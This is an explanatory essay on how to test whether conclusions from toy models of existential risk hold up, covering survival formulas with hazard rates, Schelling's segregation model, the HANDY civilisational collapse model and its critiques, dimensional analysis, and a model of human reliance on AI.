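# Testing whether conclusions from toy models of existential risk are robust

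## What a toy model of existential risk is and what it can show

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Researchers discuss causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about these risks relies on toy models, which are small mathematical models made up of a few equations. The equations might link the yearly chance of catastrophe to the level of technology, or one developer's caution to a rival's speed. Modellers mostly choose the numbers in these equations themselves, because nobody has measured them. Robustness testing checks whether a model's conclusion still holds with other numbers or other equations.

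A toy model is a very simple, highly idealised model built to isolate a mechanism rather than reproduce a real system in detail. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) characterises toy models by strong idealisation, a small number of causal factors, and a target, which is some phenomenon in the world that the model is about. Idealisation can mean leaving things out, such as the smaller planets in a model of the Earth's orbit, or deliberately distorting them, for example by assuming perfectly rational people or an infinite population. There is no sharp boundary between toy models and other models, but a modern climate simulation is clearly not a toy model because it has a large number of causal factors.

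### A model with one number in it

Suppose that every year brings the same 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. That chance per unit of time is the hazard rate, $h$. Adding up the hazard rate over a period of $T$ years gives the cumulative hazard, $H(T)$, and the probability of surviving the period is e to the power of minus this sum:

$$S(T) = e^{-H(T)}, \qquad H(T) = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt$$

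When the hazard is constant, $H(T)$ is $h \times T$. For 100 years at 0.1% a year it is 0.1, and $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.905, so humanity has roughly a 90% chance of surviving the century. Multiplying 0.999 by itself a hundred times gives almost the same answer, because the product approaches the exponential as the years are divided into shorter and shorter intervals. Over 1,000 years the chance of survival falls to 37%, and over 10,000 years to about 1 in 22,000.

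This small example contains most of the parts of larger models. The hazard rate is a parameter, a quantity that the modeller fixes before working out the result. Its value of 0.1% is an illustrative value, which shows how the model behaves but is not based on data. The assumption that the hazard stays constant is part of the model's functional form, the shape of an equation as distinct from the numbers put into it. A hazard that starts at 0.1% and halves every century has a different functional form but the same starting number. The product $h \times T$ is a dimensionless ratio, a combination of parameters in which all units cancel. A hazard of 0.1% a year for 100 years and one of 1% a year for ten years both give a product of 0.1, and therefore the same chance of survival.

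Larger models often add normalised variables, which are quantities rescaled relative to a reference value, for example by setting the maximum or starting value to 1. If population starts at 1 and later stands at 0.4, the population has fallen by 60%. The 1 is a choice of scale, but it is easy to mistake for a measurement, especially on a graph.

### Forecasts and illustrations

Using the 90% figure as a forecast requires some evidence that the real hazard is near 0.1% a year and will stay there. The figure can also serve as an illustration, which requires only a clear link from assumptions to result. In this case, it illustrates how a yearly risk too small to notice becomes a large one over many centuries if it never goes away. A reader can check that with a calculator, and it holds whether or not the true hazard is near 0.1%.

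Analysts of existential risk rely on illustrations because they have little data on which to base forecasts. An actuary can estimate the hazard of death at age 70 by counting people who died at 70, but there are no past extinctions of humanity to count, and their absence is weak evidence about the hazard. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for about eighty years. If the existential hazard over that time had been 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving would have been 92%; at 1% a year, it would still have been 45%. A tenfold lower hazard therefore makes survival only about twice as likely. The record is also hard to interpret because nobody would be around to observe one that included an extinction.

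The long history of the human species is evidence about old dangers. If asteroids and volcanoes had posed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year for the few hundred thousand years that humans have existed, there would be almost no chance of anyone being here. This suggests that the natural risk is much lower, although the inference is complicated by the fact that people can only observe a history in which humans survived. But this history contains no information about engineered viruses or machines more capable than their makers, because these are new or do not exist yet.

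An illustration needs less evidence than a forecast. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what we can learn from one, mostly using a model of housing as their example.

### Schelling's coins

The economist Thomas Schelling published his model of residential segregation in 1971, and in a 1978 book he gave a version that can be worked by hand with coins. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) retells the instructions. Dimes and pennies are scattered over an eight-by-eight grid, with at most one coin to a square and some squares left empty. Dimes stand for households of one group and pennies for households of another. A household is content if at least, say, a third of its neighbours on the surrounding squares belong to its own group. The player picks a household that is not content, moves it to the nearest empty square where it would be, and repeats this until every household is content.

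The board ends up sharply segregated, even though no household wanted that. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

A household that wants at least a third of its eight neighbours to be from its own group needs three. If the two groups are equal in number and randomly mixed, the chance that it has two or fewer is 37 in 256, so about one household in seven starts out discontented (ignoring edges and empty squares). When a discontented household moves, its old neighbours from the same group lose one of their own, and some of them drop below a third. Its arrival also slightly lowers the other group's share of the new neighbourhood. These changes set off further moves, each taking a household to a place where its group is less scarce.

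The model is hopeless as a description of Chicago. Every household can see the colour of all its neighbours and can always afford to move. The model has no incomes, landlords, lenders or laws, and it starts with households scattered at random, as no real city did. Yet many economists and philosophers think they learned something from it, though they disagree about what.

### What one can learn from it

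Reutlinger and colleagues start from the idea that a scientist understands a phenomenon through a model when the model explains the phenomenon and the scientist can grasp the model. A how-actually explanation rests on assumptions that are true, or nearly true, of the real case. A how-possibly explanation cites factors that could cause the phenomenon and leaves open whether they did.

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that whether a toy model provides how-actually or how-possibly understanding depends largely on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers can use that theory to add the other planets and calculate a better orbit, which is a good reason to treat the simple model as approximately true. Schelling's model is autonomous, meaning that no confirmed theory of cities contains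 it. We are not entitled to assume that the factors it omits, such as income, make no difference to segregation. Even if the model captures a tendency that would appear if nothing interfered, we can't work out from it what happens in a real city, because neighbourhoods have no equivalent of the laws of composition that determine how tendencies combine in physics. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that Schelling's model yields only how-possibly understanding, though they do not extend this to every autonomous model.

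Reutlinger and colleagues think how-possibly understanding is valuable. If people believe that segregation can only come from strong prejudice, a model that produces segregation without strong prejudice is the right kind of answer. A toy model can also be a starting point for a more accurate one. In one model of incomes, randomly chosen pairs of people pool all their money and split it at random. Letting people hold back some savings brought the results closer to real data. Simple models are also easier to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents whose characteristics were based on demographic data, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that researchers can grasp it in the sense that understanding requires.

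Many models of existential risk are autonomous, meaning that no well-established theory supports them. A toy model of an asteroid's path is supported by Newtonian mechanics. No comparable theory supports a model of two laboratories racing to build a dangerous technology, or an equation that makes the hazard rate fall as societies grow richer. The survival formula is sound probability theory, but that does not show that the hazard rates a modeller enters into it are correct.

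Nguyen (2019) argues in *It's Not a Game* that toy models deserve more credit. He rejects the assumption that a model must resemble its target to represent it accurately. Without that assumption, he thinks, a highly idealised model can be accurate in the same way as a complex one, although it trades precision for generality. Its accuracy depends on how its result is translated into a claim about the target. The claim to carry over from the segregation model to Chicago is that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' colour is susceptible to segregation, not that a given board and order of moves ends in a given pattern. A city can be susceptible even if other forces prevent segregation, just as smoking disposes people to lung cancer even if they never get it.

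The translated claim is hard to fault, but it is weaker than it sounds. A city can be susceptible to segregation and yet be segregated for some other reason. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as practised in America. By contrast, *Ethnic preferences and residential segregation* sides with the sociologist Mark Fossett, whose simulations challenge the view, prevalent among demographers, that institutional discrimination is the essential cause. Nguyen's reading of the model is compatible with either view. Similarly, one could accept that a race between laboratories is susceptible to disaster without knowing whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million.

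Sugden treats Schelling's model as an imaginary city rather than a simplified picture of a real one. On his view, we reason from it to real cities by induction, just as we reason from one real city to another. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland, on the assumption that similar forces operate there. But Cleveland's geography may be no more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's, and Sugden sees no reason to allow inferences between real cities while forbidding them from an imaginary city to a real one. He thinks the inference is stronger when the imaginary world is more credible, in the way that a realistic novel is credible when its invented characters behave as such people would.

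Sugden describes several forms of inference from a model to the real world, but only prediction is available for human extinction. In explanation, we observe both the mechanism and the outcome in the real world and infer that the mechanism causes the outcome. We can also reason backwards from an observed outcome to the mechanism. Both forms require the outcome to have happened, and human extinction has not. In prediction, we start from the premise that the mechanism operates in the real world and infer that the outcome will follow. For technologies that do not exist yet, even that premise is a guess. Models of the collapse of single societies are less limited, because such collapses have happened.

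Philosophers call a model minimal when the modeller does not claim that it resembles a real system, is credible, or rests on a confirmed theory. Till Grüne-Yanoff holds that people can learn even from minimal models, in the sense of gaining good reason to change their confidence that something is impossible or necessary. For example, someone who was sure that segregation must come from strong prejudice should be less sure after seeing Schelling's model. *Probing Possibilities* (2019) takes the related view that toy, minimal and exploratory models add to knowledge by helping people explore what is possible, even when the models do not fit any particular real system. *Talk about toy models* goes further and uses the Kac ring, a simple model from statistical mechanics, to explain how a toy model can be important without representing anything.

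Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, denies that minimal models alone can teach anyone about real targets. He objects that their defenders have not explained which features of the models make this learning possible, and he argues that it requires added information or presuppositions about the target. The objection has force when applied to Schelling. The person who believed in strong prejudice was talking about people in towns, and a result about coins does not bear on that belief until someone adds that people do have mild preferences and do move house because of them. Readers supply this premise about housing from their own lives, probably without noticing. They have no such experience with a new weapon or a machine more capable than its makers, so the modeller has to state the missing premises and defend them.

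### New numbers and new structure

A result from a toy model is worth little if it disappears as soon as a detail changes. A conclusion has parameter robustness if it holds when the parameter values change but the equations stay the same. It has structural robustness if it holds when the equations, the actors or the causal links change. For example, Sugden reports from his own experiments that he is confident segregation would appear under other parameter values, but not quite as confident that it would appear on a board of triangles or hexagons. As he says, these tests stay within the world of models. Whether agreement among models is evidence about the real world is a separate dispute.

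The Schelling model produces its famous result only over a broad middle range of parameter values, bounded by thresholds, which are values at which a model's behaviour changes in kind. Let $p$ be the largest share of neighbours from the other group that a household will accept. If $p$ is 0.9, a household with eight neighbours moves only if all eight belong to the other group. On a well-mixed board that is true of 1 household in 256 away from the edges, so hardly anyone moves and the board stays mixed. This contradicts Sugden, who writes that segregation evolves for every $p$ below 1. At the other extreme, *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) reports that when households demand a very high share of their own kind, satisfactory sites become so rare that the households fail to coordinate. One of Fossett's published findings also depended on the range of values. He had explored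 only those that matched conditions in Detroit, and the finding needed qualification when *Ethnic preferences and residential segregation* extended the range.

Changes of structure give more mixed results. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* compares 54 variants of the rules and finds only three classes of behaviour, which differ in the number of transitions between one kind of outcome and another. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012) model households that prefer to be in the minority. These households still tend to end up segregated as long as they care about the make-up of their wider community. This undermines the usual explanation of segregation in Schelling's model, even though the result itself persists. Muldoon and colleagues trace segregation in their models to the similar information that agents of one type have, a process quite unlike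 Schelling's. If opposite preferences can both produce a segregated city, then a city's segregation is very weak evidence of what its residents prefer.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has questioned the structural robustness of Schelling's result on other grounds. If people always want more integration and do not mind whether they are in the majority or the minority, the pattern that emerges depends on the shape of the space. Sugden replied in 2009 that this replaces Schelling's assumption about preferences with a wholly different one, and so does not count against Schelling's conjecture. He is right about the conjecture as Schelling framed it. But someone who claims that segregation is robust in general, without saying which assumptions stay fixed, cannot give the same reply.

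Sugden describes theorists as looking for the assumptions that are "doing the work" in a model. A stricter term is "driving assumption", meaning one whose replacement by a reasonable alternative reverses or removes the conclusion. In the one-number model of survival, the driving assumption is that the hazard is constant. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the long run. A constant hazard of 1% or 0.001% changes only how long it takes. But if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves at the end of each century, the first century adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and the total never passes 0.2. Humanity then survives indefinitely with a probability of about 82%. Testing only other constant values would not have shown that the conclusion depends on the hazard staying constant.

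## Stating the conclusion as a possibility, a direction, a threshold or a number

The claim that a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain in the long run is easy to test because both the assumption and the outcome are explicit. Most published conclusions are less explicit. "Inequality leads to collapse" could mean that an unequal society can collapse, that more inequality always makes things worse, or that a particular society will collapse this century. These claims need different evidence, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others. A tester therefore has to decide which claim to test before changing any numbers in the model.

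### Five kinds of claim

One can rewrite most conclusions from toy models of catastrophe as one or more of the following claims.

| Claim | Example | What it needs from the parameter values | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An unequal society can collapse. | One set of values that nobody can rule out | Proof that no such set gives the outcome, or an error in the run that produced it |
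| Direction | More inequality lowers the population that Nature can support. | The same sign across the whole stated range | One set of values in that range where the effect vanishes or reverses |
| Threshold | Above some rate of depletion, the population never settles down. | Values on both sides of the change, and measured values if the claim gives its location | A gradual change, or both outcomes at the same value |
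| Ranking | Cutting inequality prevents collapse better than cutting depletion. | The relative sizes of the two effects | One plausible set of values where the order flips |
| Number | Collapse comes in about 250 years. | Measured values, the right equations and a known starting point | Equally plausible values that give a clearly different answer |

A possibility claim requires the least evidence of the four, and it suits how-possibly understanding, which concerns how an outcome could occur. A single run can establish it if the input values are admissible and the computer solved the equations correctly.

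A claim about a direction, threshold or ranking needs no measurements if algebra shows that it holds for all parameter values. For example, halving a constant annual hazard $h$ for a century always reduces risk more than removing it for the first 30 years, because the cumulative hazard over the century is $50h$ with halving and $70h$ with removal. But calculating the probability of surviving the century under either policy requires knowing $h$.

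### HANDY's four equations

HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, is a model of a society that lives off its natural resources. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, started from the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with people as the predator and Nature as the prey. They added stored wealth, which lets a population keep growing after it has outrun its resources, and they divided people into commoners and elites. The model follows the number of commoners $x_C$, the number of elites $x_E$, Nature $y$ and wealth $w$, with a dot for the rate of change:

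$$\dot{x}_C = (\beta_C - \alpha_C)\,x_C, \qquad \dot{x}_E = (\beta_E - \alpha_E)\,x_E$$

$$\dot{y} = \gamma y(\lambda - y) - \delta x_C y, \qquad \dot{w} = \delta x_C y - C_C - C_E$$

Each class grows by its birth rate $\beta$ and shrinks by its death rate $\alpha$. Nature regrows towards a maximum $\lambda$, at a speed set by $\gamma$, and loses whatever the commoners extract. Only commoners work, and $\delta$ measures how much each extracts from a given amount of Nature. What they extract goes into the store of wealth, from which both classes consume.

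A commoner normally consumes a subsistence amount $s$ a year, and an elite consumes $\kappa$ times as much. If wealth falls below a threshold $w_{th}$, both classes cut their consumption in the same proportion:

$$C_C = \min\!\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) s\,x_C, \qquad C_E = \min\!\left(1, \frac{w}{w_{th}}\right) \kappa s\,x_E$$

Commoners start to starve at once, and their death rate climbs from its normal level towards a famine level. Elites starve only when their consumption drops below $s$. With $\kappa$ at 100, this happens when wealth has fallen to 1% of the threshold.

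Motesharrei's (2014) dissertation, *Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction*, which includes the HANDY paper as a chapter, lists "typical" parameter values and cites no source for them. Births are 3% a year in both classes. Deaths are 1% a year in good times and 7% in famine. Nature's maximum, $\lambda$, is 100 "eco-dollars", a unit the modellers invented because the equations require Nature and wealth to be measured in the same unit. Subsistence is 0.0005 eco-dollars per person per year. These values are illustrative, and some are hard to interpret. For example, the regeneration rate $\gamma$ is listed as 0.01, but the equation multiplies it by $\lambda$, so badly depleted Nature regrows at almost 100% a year rather than 1%, which is very fast for a forest or soil.

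### What happened in the runs

Motesharrei and his co-authors varied mainly $\delta$ and $\kappa$. In an egalitarian society, which has no elites, a depletion rate of $\delta^* = 6.67$ millionths supports the most people, 75,000 with the listed values. In an equitable society, workers and non-workers consume equally, while in an unequal society elites consume 10 or 100 times as much as commoners.

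| Society | $\kappa$ | $\delta$ (millionths) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | – | 6.67 | Settles smoothly at 75,000 people |
| Egalitarian | – | 16.7 | Overshoots, then settles at 48,000 |
| Egalitarian | – | 26.7 | Repeated booms and crashes |
| Egalitarian | – | 36.7 | Permanent collapse of people and Nature |
| Equitable | 1 | 8.33 to 43.3 | The same four outcomes in the same order |
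| Unequal | 100 | 6.67 | Both classes die out and Nature recovers |
| Unequal | 100 | 100 | Fast, permanent collapse of people and Nature |
| Unequal | 10 | 6.35 | Settles smoothly, with different birth rates |
| Unequal | 10 | 13 | Oscillates, then settles at a lower population |

The runs already contain counterexamples to some plausible claims about direction. For example, more depletion lowers the population that Nature can support when depletion is above $\delta^*$, but raises it below $\delta^*$, where people extract too little.

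Adding non-workers also does not always make collapse more likely. The equitable society with the highest depletion collapsed when it started with 100 workers and 25 non-workers. When Motesharrei raised the starting number of non-workers to 600, the society reached a steady state, because six in seven people now extracted nothing.

The unequal run at $\delta^*$ repeats the first egalitarian run with a tiny elite added. The two runs look the same for about 500 years. Then the elites become numerous enough to consume the commoners' share, the commoners die out, and the elites die out after them. The elite population starts at 0.001 of a person, which is mathematically acceptable but shows how little the run resembles the history of any society.

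### From thought experiment to headline

Motesharrei and colleagues wrote that they intended their model as a framework for "thought experiments" about collapse and how to avoid it, not as a description of individual cases, which suggests a claim about what is possible. But a reader could reasonably take the conclusion as a forecast, because they also described their measure of carrying capacity as a practical means of detecting a collapse early and wrote that the unequal scenarios came closest to the world today. The article's highlights, copied in P2P Foundation's *HANDY Model for Civilisational Collapse Scenarios*, refer to both a "thought-experiment model" and "forecasting collapses".

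On 14 March 2014 The Guardian ran a story headlined "Nasa-funded study: industrial civilisation headed for 'irreversible collapse'?" Wall's *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study* reports that by 20 March people had shared the story more than 113,000 times on Facebook and other outlets had picked it up. That day NASA stated that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the study and did not endorse its conclusions. The researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA activity.

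In The Guardian's *Did Nasa fund 'civilisation collapse' study, or not?* (2014), the journalist who broke the story defended the phrase "Nasa-funded", because the paper acknowledges a NASA grant and the lead author's institute confirmed that he had spent some of this minor support on HANDY. The journalist conceded that later coverage had turned "Nasa-funded study" into "Nasa study", and a set of hypothetical scenarios into an announcement that society was doomed. The concession was fair but incomplete, because the original headline had already moved from a general model to industrial civilisation, although it was phrased as a question. The argument over funding also had no bearing on whether HANDY can support a forecast.

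A better objection in the exchange was that HANDY lacks a precise concept of collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter raised it, and an updated version of the reply accepted that he might be right. The archaeologist Adam Smith, whom the journalist quoted in HANDY's defence, said that political orders collapse constantly but civilisations rarely do. In HANDY, collapse means that the population falls to almost nothing, but Motesharrei lets the famine death rate stand for emigration as well as starvation, disease and war. Emigration can empty a region but not the world, so even if HANDY perfectly fitted the history of an abandoned city, it would not be a model of extinction.

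### Other equations, other starting points

*Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model* (Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma, 2019) removes the elites from the model. It also leaves open the two functions that give population growth and consumption per person at each level of reserves per person, and requires only that they have certain general shapes. For instance, the population must shrink when reserves run out.

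Under these conditions they derived a threshold for how much each person consumes when reserves are at the level where births just balance deaths. The threshold is the amount one worker can extract from untouched Nature. If each person consumes more than that, the system has no steady state with people in it, and a state without people attracts it. If each person consumes less, a steady state with people exists, although it may be unstable and give way to endless cycles. The claim is unusually strong because it covers a whole family of equations.

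The course of a collapse was much less robust. When growth increased linearly with reserves, the population died out very slowly in every run that met the conditions for keeping reserves positive. With exponential functions, Grammaticos and colleagues got a roughly symmetrical rise and fall, or a sudden plunge when they changed some parameter values. In another run the population came close to extinction, exhausted its non-renewable reserves and then recovered. They concluded that the outcome depends strongly on the details of the model, but that a collapse or near-collapse is possible.

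Their threshold concerns a society that consumes more than it produces, rather than one that extracts too much. In egalitarian HANDY, the same condition holds when $\delta$ is below half of $\delta^*$. Motesharrei mentions that such a society would collapse while Nature was still plentiful, but dismisses the case because hungry people would extract more. That reason is less convincing if people can live for a while on a stockpile, such as fossil fuel.

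Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026) gave that stockpile its own equation in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* and capped how much one person can extract from renewable resources. In their runs with constant consumption per person, collapse was inevitable if consumption exceeded the cap. With a cap of 1, consumption of 1.5 led to collapse and consumption of 0.6 led to a steady state. At 1.05, the decline was so slow that people living through it might have mistaken it for stability. Tripling the initial stockpile raised the peak population and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. One therefore has to estimate the stockpile to say when collapse would happen, but not to say what level of consumption would cause it.

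Staying below the ceiling did not always prevent collapse. In one run shown by Badoual and colleagues, the population met their conditions for a steady state and collapsed anyway. They also let the population damage Nature's capacity to regenerate. Permanent damage inevitably led to collapse, but recoverable damage could allow long-term survival even after a delay, and late interventions often averted extinction.

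Starting points also matter when a model has more than one possible long-run outcome. Tonnelier's *Sustainability or societal collapse, dynamics and bifurcations of the handy model* maps the long-run behaviour of the version with elites for different values of depletion and inequality. This is a bifurcation analysis, a search for the values at which the long-run outcomes change in number or kind. For some values, a sustainable equilibrium coexists with cycles of prosperity and collapse, so two societies with identical parameters can have different fates because they began differently. A threshold claim such as "sustainable below this value, cyclical above it" is therefore false in that region, and a correct claim has to include the starting point.

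### Random shocks

In *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024) added a random increase or decrease in population to each year of egalitarian HANDY. They fixed the typical size of these changes in advance and ran each setting 1,000 times, with each run covering 1,500 simulated years.

With shocks of about 3% of the population, no run collapsed at $\delta^*$ or at 2.5 times $\delta^*$, and fewer than 1% did at four times. At 5.5 times $\delta^*$, where every run without shocks collapses, about 10% had not collapsed after 1,000 years. With shocks of 10%, the oscillations disappeared. More than 40% of the runs at four times $\delta^*$ collapsed within 1,000 years, whereas without shocks the society cycles indefinitely at that value. Even at $\delta^*$, half the runs collapsed when the shocks reached about 25%.

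The paper's abstract describes HANDY's results as robust to shocks of up to about 10%, but its conclusion gives 3%, and the runs support the lower figure. Patry and colleagues regard large shocks as extremely rare in the real world, but Badoual and colleagues point out that this depends on what counts as large. The test applied shocks to people but not to Nature, and each year's shock was independent of the last, so it did not cover a long drought or a lasting loss of farmland. It also did not address inequality, because the model had no elites.

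Patry and colleagues, who include Kalnay and Rivas, also state that HANDY applies to societies between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. This is hard to reconcile with the original remark about the world today.

### Which of HANDY's claims stand

Over-extraction can crash a population that has no elites. Repeated crashes appear in the original runs and persist under small shocks. The single-class models of Grammaticos and Badoual also produce cycles.

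Inequality alone can also destroy a society permanently, as one can check without a computer. At $\delta^*$, a commoner working with untouched Nature produces twice what a commoner needs for the commoner population to stay steady. Elites consume $\kappa$ times as much, so they use up the whole surplus once there is one elite for every $\kappa$ commoners. Both classes have the same birth rate and elites never die faster than commoners, so the ratio of elites to commoners can never fall. The result depends on nobody changing class. Badoual and colleagues report that later modellers sometimes averted the collapse by letting some elites become commoners.

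The claim that inequality lowers the largest sustainable population is a claim about direction, and it holds for every parameter value that allows a steady state. With $\psi$ elites for each commoner, an unequal society can sustain at most a fraction $(1+\psi)/(1+\kappa\psi)$ of the egalitarian maximum, which is below 1 whenever $\kappa$ is above 1. In the run with $\kappa$ at 10, $\psi$ was 0.65, which gives 22%.

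The model's equations do not support the permanent collapse of an egalitarian society. Both terms in the equation for Nature contain Nature itself, $y$, as a factor, so it can become very small but never reach zero. The population shrinks by at most 4% a year. As it falls, extraction falls too, and eventually Nature regrows much faster than the remaining people die. The permanence must therefore have come from the numerical method. Motesharrei advanced the equations in steps of one year, and a step that long can carry Nature below zero. Patry and colleagues describe this problem and set Nature to zero when it happens. It would be reasonable to add a rule that a nearly exhausted forest cannot regrow, but the HANDY paper counted it as an advantage that the model produced irreversible collapses without one.

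Their advice on population growth also fails, at least as a general claim about direction. They concluded that an unequal society needs major reductions in population growth to avoid collapse. In their own successful run, they cut the elites' birth rate from 3% to 2% but raised the commoners' from 3% to 6.5%. With $\kappa$ at 10 and the listed death rates, their condition for a steady state with both classes requires commoner births of at least 6.4% a year. The condition is an exact equality, so a small change in any of these rates destroys that steady state.

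Neither remedy is better in every case. In the unequal run at $\delta^*$, depletion is already at the level that would be best without elites, and removing the inequality saves the society. An egalitarian society has no inequality to remove, so only lower depletion helps.

The thresholds for depletion can be stated only with qualifications, because their positions depend on values that nobody has measured, and for some values the starting point determines the outcome.

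The numerical claims have no support. In the unequal case at $\delta^*$, the elite population grows by 2% a year until late in the run, so starting with one elite instead of a thousandth of one would bring it to any given size about 350 years sooner. The proposed early warning has a similar weakness. Falling wealth is meant to signal that the population has passed its carrying capacity, but the full collapse came about 250 years after that signal in one unequal run and more than 400 years after it in the other.

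The abstract's phrase "in agreement with the historical record" overstates what the runs show, since nobody fitted the parameters to a historical society. Motesharrei also cites Easter Island as a society that exhausted its natural resources and collapsed, but Badoual and colleagues write that recent research has refuted the supposed population crash there.

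## Removing units and finding the ratios that matter

Some of HANDY's unmeasured values matter only in combination. If the modellers had chosen an eco-dollar ten times larger, they would have listed 0.1 instead of 0.01 for the regeneration rate $\gamma$ and 10 instead of 100 for Nature's maximum $\lambda$, and described the same society. The product $\gamma\lambda$ stays the same, so a critic can compare it with the model's other rates, such as the birth rate.

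Nondimensionalisation means rewriting a model's equations so that every unit cancels. This combines the original parameters into dimensionless ratios, usually leaving fewer quantities to argue about.

### A hazard that fades

An equation that describes something real has to stay true whatever units we use. *The Physical Basis of Dimensional Analysis* (Sonin, 2001) gives the example of a man whose mass in kilograms happens to equal his height in inches. The match disappears if he weighs himself in pounds, so it only reflects the choice of units. For the same reason, an exponent must be a pure number, as the one in the survival formula is.

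Suppose the hazard rate starts at $h$ and then falls exponentially at rate $d$, perhaps because people learn to manage a dangerous technology. The chance $S$ of having survived until time $t$ then obeys

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -h\,e^{-dt}\,S$$

The procedure has four steps.

1. List the parameters and their units. Here $h$ and $d$ are both rates per year.
2. Choose a reference scale for each variable that has a unit. Only time needs one, because $S$ is already a pure number. A convenient scale is $1/d$, the time in which the hazard falls to 37% of its starting value.
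3. Rewrite the equation on the new scale. With $\tau = d\,t$ it becomes $dS/d\tau = -(h/d)\,e^{-\tau}S$.
4. Count what is left. The only remaining parameter is the ratio $h/d$.

The sum of $e^{-\tau}$ over the whole future is 1, so the chance of surviving for ever is

$$S(\infty) = e^{-h/d}$$

| Starting hazard $h$ (a year) | Rate of fall $d$ (a year) | $h/d$ | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
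| 1% | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 5 | 0.7% |

A starting hazard $h$ of 0.1% a year can mean near-safety or near-certain catastrophe, depending on $d$. Two people who argue over whether $h$ is 1% or 0.1% therefore settle nothing about long-run survival until they also discuss $d$. A single ratio also determines the risk in a well-known model of two teams racing to build advanced AI.

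By Buckingham's pi theorem, a result that depends on $n$ quantities, $k$ of which have units that cannot be built from one another, can be written in terms of $n-k$ dimensionless ratios. The falling hazard has two parameters and one unit, the year, so one ratio is left. Survival over a limited period $T$ adds a third quantity but no new unit, which leaves two ratios, $h/d$ and $dT$. If $h$ and $d$ are both 1% per year, the chance of surviving the first century is 53%.

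Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, published the theorem in 1914, although MIT OpenCourseWare lists earlier versions from 1892 and 1911. NIST's *The Life of (Buckingham) Pi* explains it using an ellipse inside a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$. The ratio $a/b$ determines the ellipse's shape, so doubling both sides changes only its size.

The theorem shows that the chance of surviving for ever depends on $h/d$, but one has to solve the equation to learn that the dependence is exponential. The theorem also requires a complete list of quantities, and Sonin calls making that list the most important step. If the hazard falls to a small permanent level instead of to zero, the list above is missing a parameter, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero for any value of $h/d$.

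### What normalising leaves in place

Modellers often simplify their equations by setting one rate to 1. If the hazard falls at a rate $d$ of 1% a year, setting $d$ to 1 makes the century the unit of time, and a starting hazard of 0.1% a year becomes 0.1. That 0.1 is the ratio of the starting hazard to $d$, so defending it takes evidence about both rates, even though the model now appears to contain one fewer assumption.

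Rescaling a quantity to lie between 0 and 1 does not make all values in that range equally likely. The ratio $h/d$ can take any positive value, but $h/(h+d)$ lies between 0 and 1 and contains the same information. An analyst who knows nothing about either rate and treats all values of $h/(h+d)$ as equally likely would put the chance that humanity's long-run survival probability is below 1% at 18%. A second analyst who knows just as little might instead treat all values of the survival probability as equally likely, since it also lies between 0 and 1, and would put that chance at 1%.

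### When only the order has meaning

A hazard rate has a unit, but many models of society include an index, such as "human capability" between 0 and 1, that has no unit and no measuring procedure. Sonin counts a number as a physical quantity only if there is a procedure for establishing whether two samples are equal and another for adding them. Length qualifies because we can compare two rods and lay them end to end. Temperature in Celsius does not, because a thermometer can show that two rooms are equally warm, but there is no matching way to add their temperatures, and 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

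A capability scale is at best like a thermometer's. An examination may show that one surgeon is better than another, but adding their scores doesn't give a meaningful total. If only the order of the values has meaning, replacing every value with its cube loses nothing, so a conclusion about the index must hold under any change of scale that preserves order. The claim that practice makes people more capable meets this requirement, but the claim that it makes them twice as capable does not.

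A recent model of dependence on AI shows what the test can remove. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a society with human capability $H$ and a share $D$ of tasks that people delegate to AI. The capability of the AI, $K$, is a fixed number on the same scale as $H$:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

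In the first equation, people learn at rate $\alpha$ from the tasks they still do themselves, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at rate $\beta$ in proportion to what they delegate. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. In the second equation, delegation spreads at rate $\gamma$ when the AI is better than people and at rate $\delta$ when other people delegate.

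Park and colleagues simulated this with 100 people over 200 time steps, adding random noise and occasional AI failures. They ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of $K$. Average final capability dropped steeply as $K$ rose. They put the threshold, $K^*$, at about 0.85, where the drop was steepest, and concluded that slightly better AI could cause a sudden collapse of human skill. The name comes from an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises predators and their prey.

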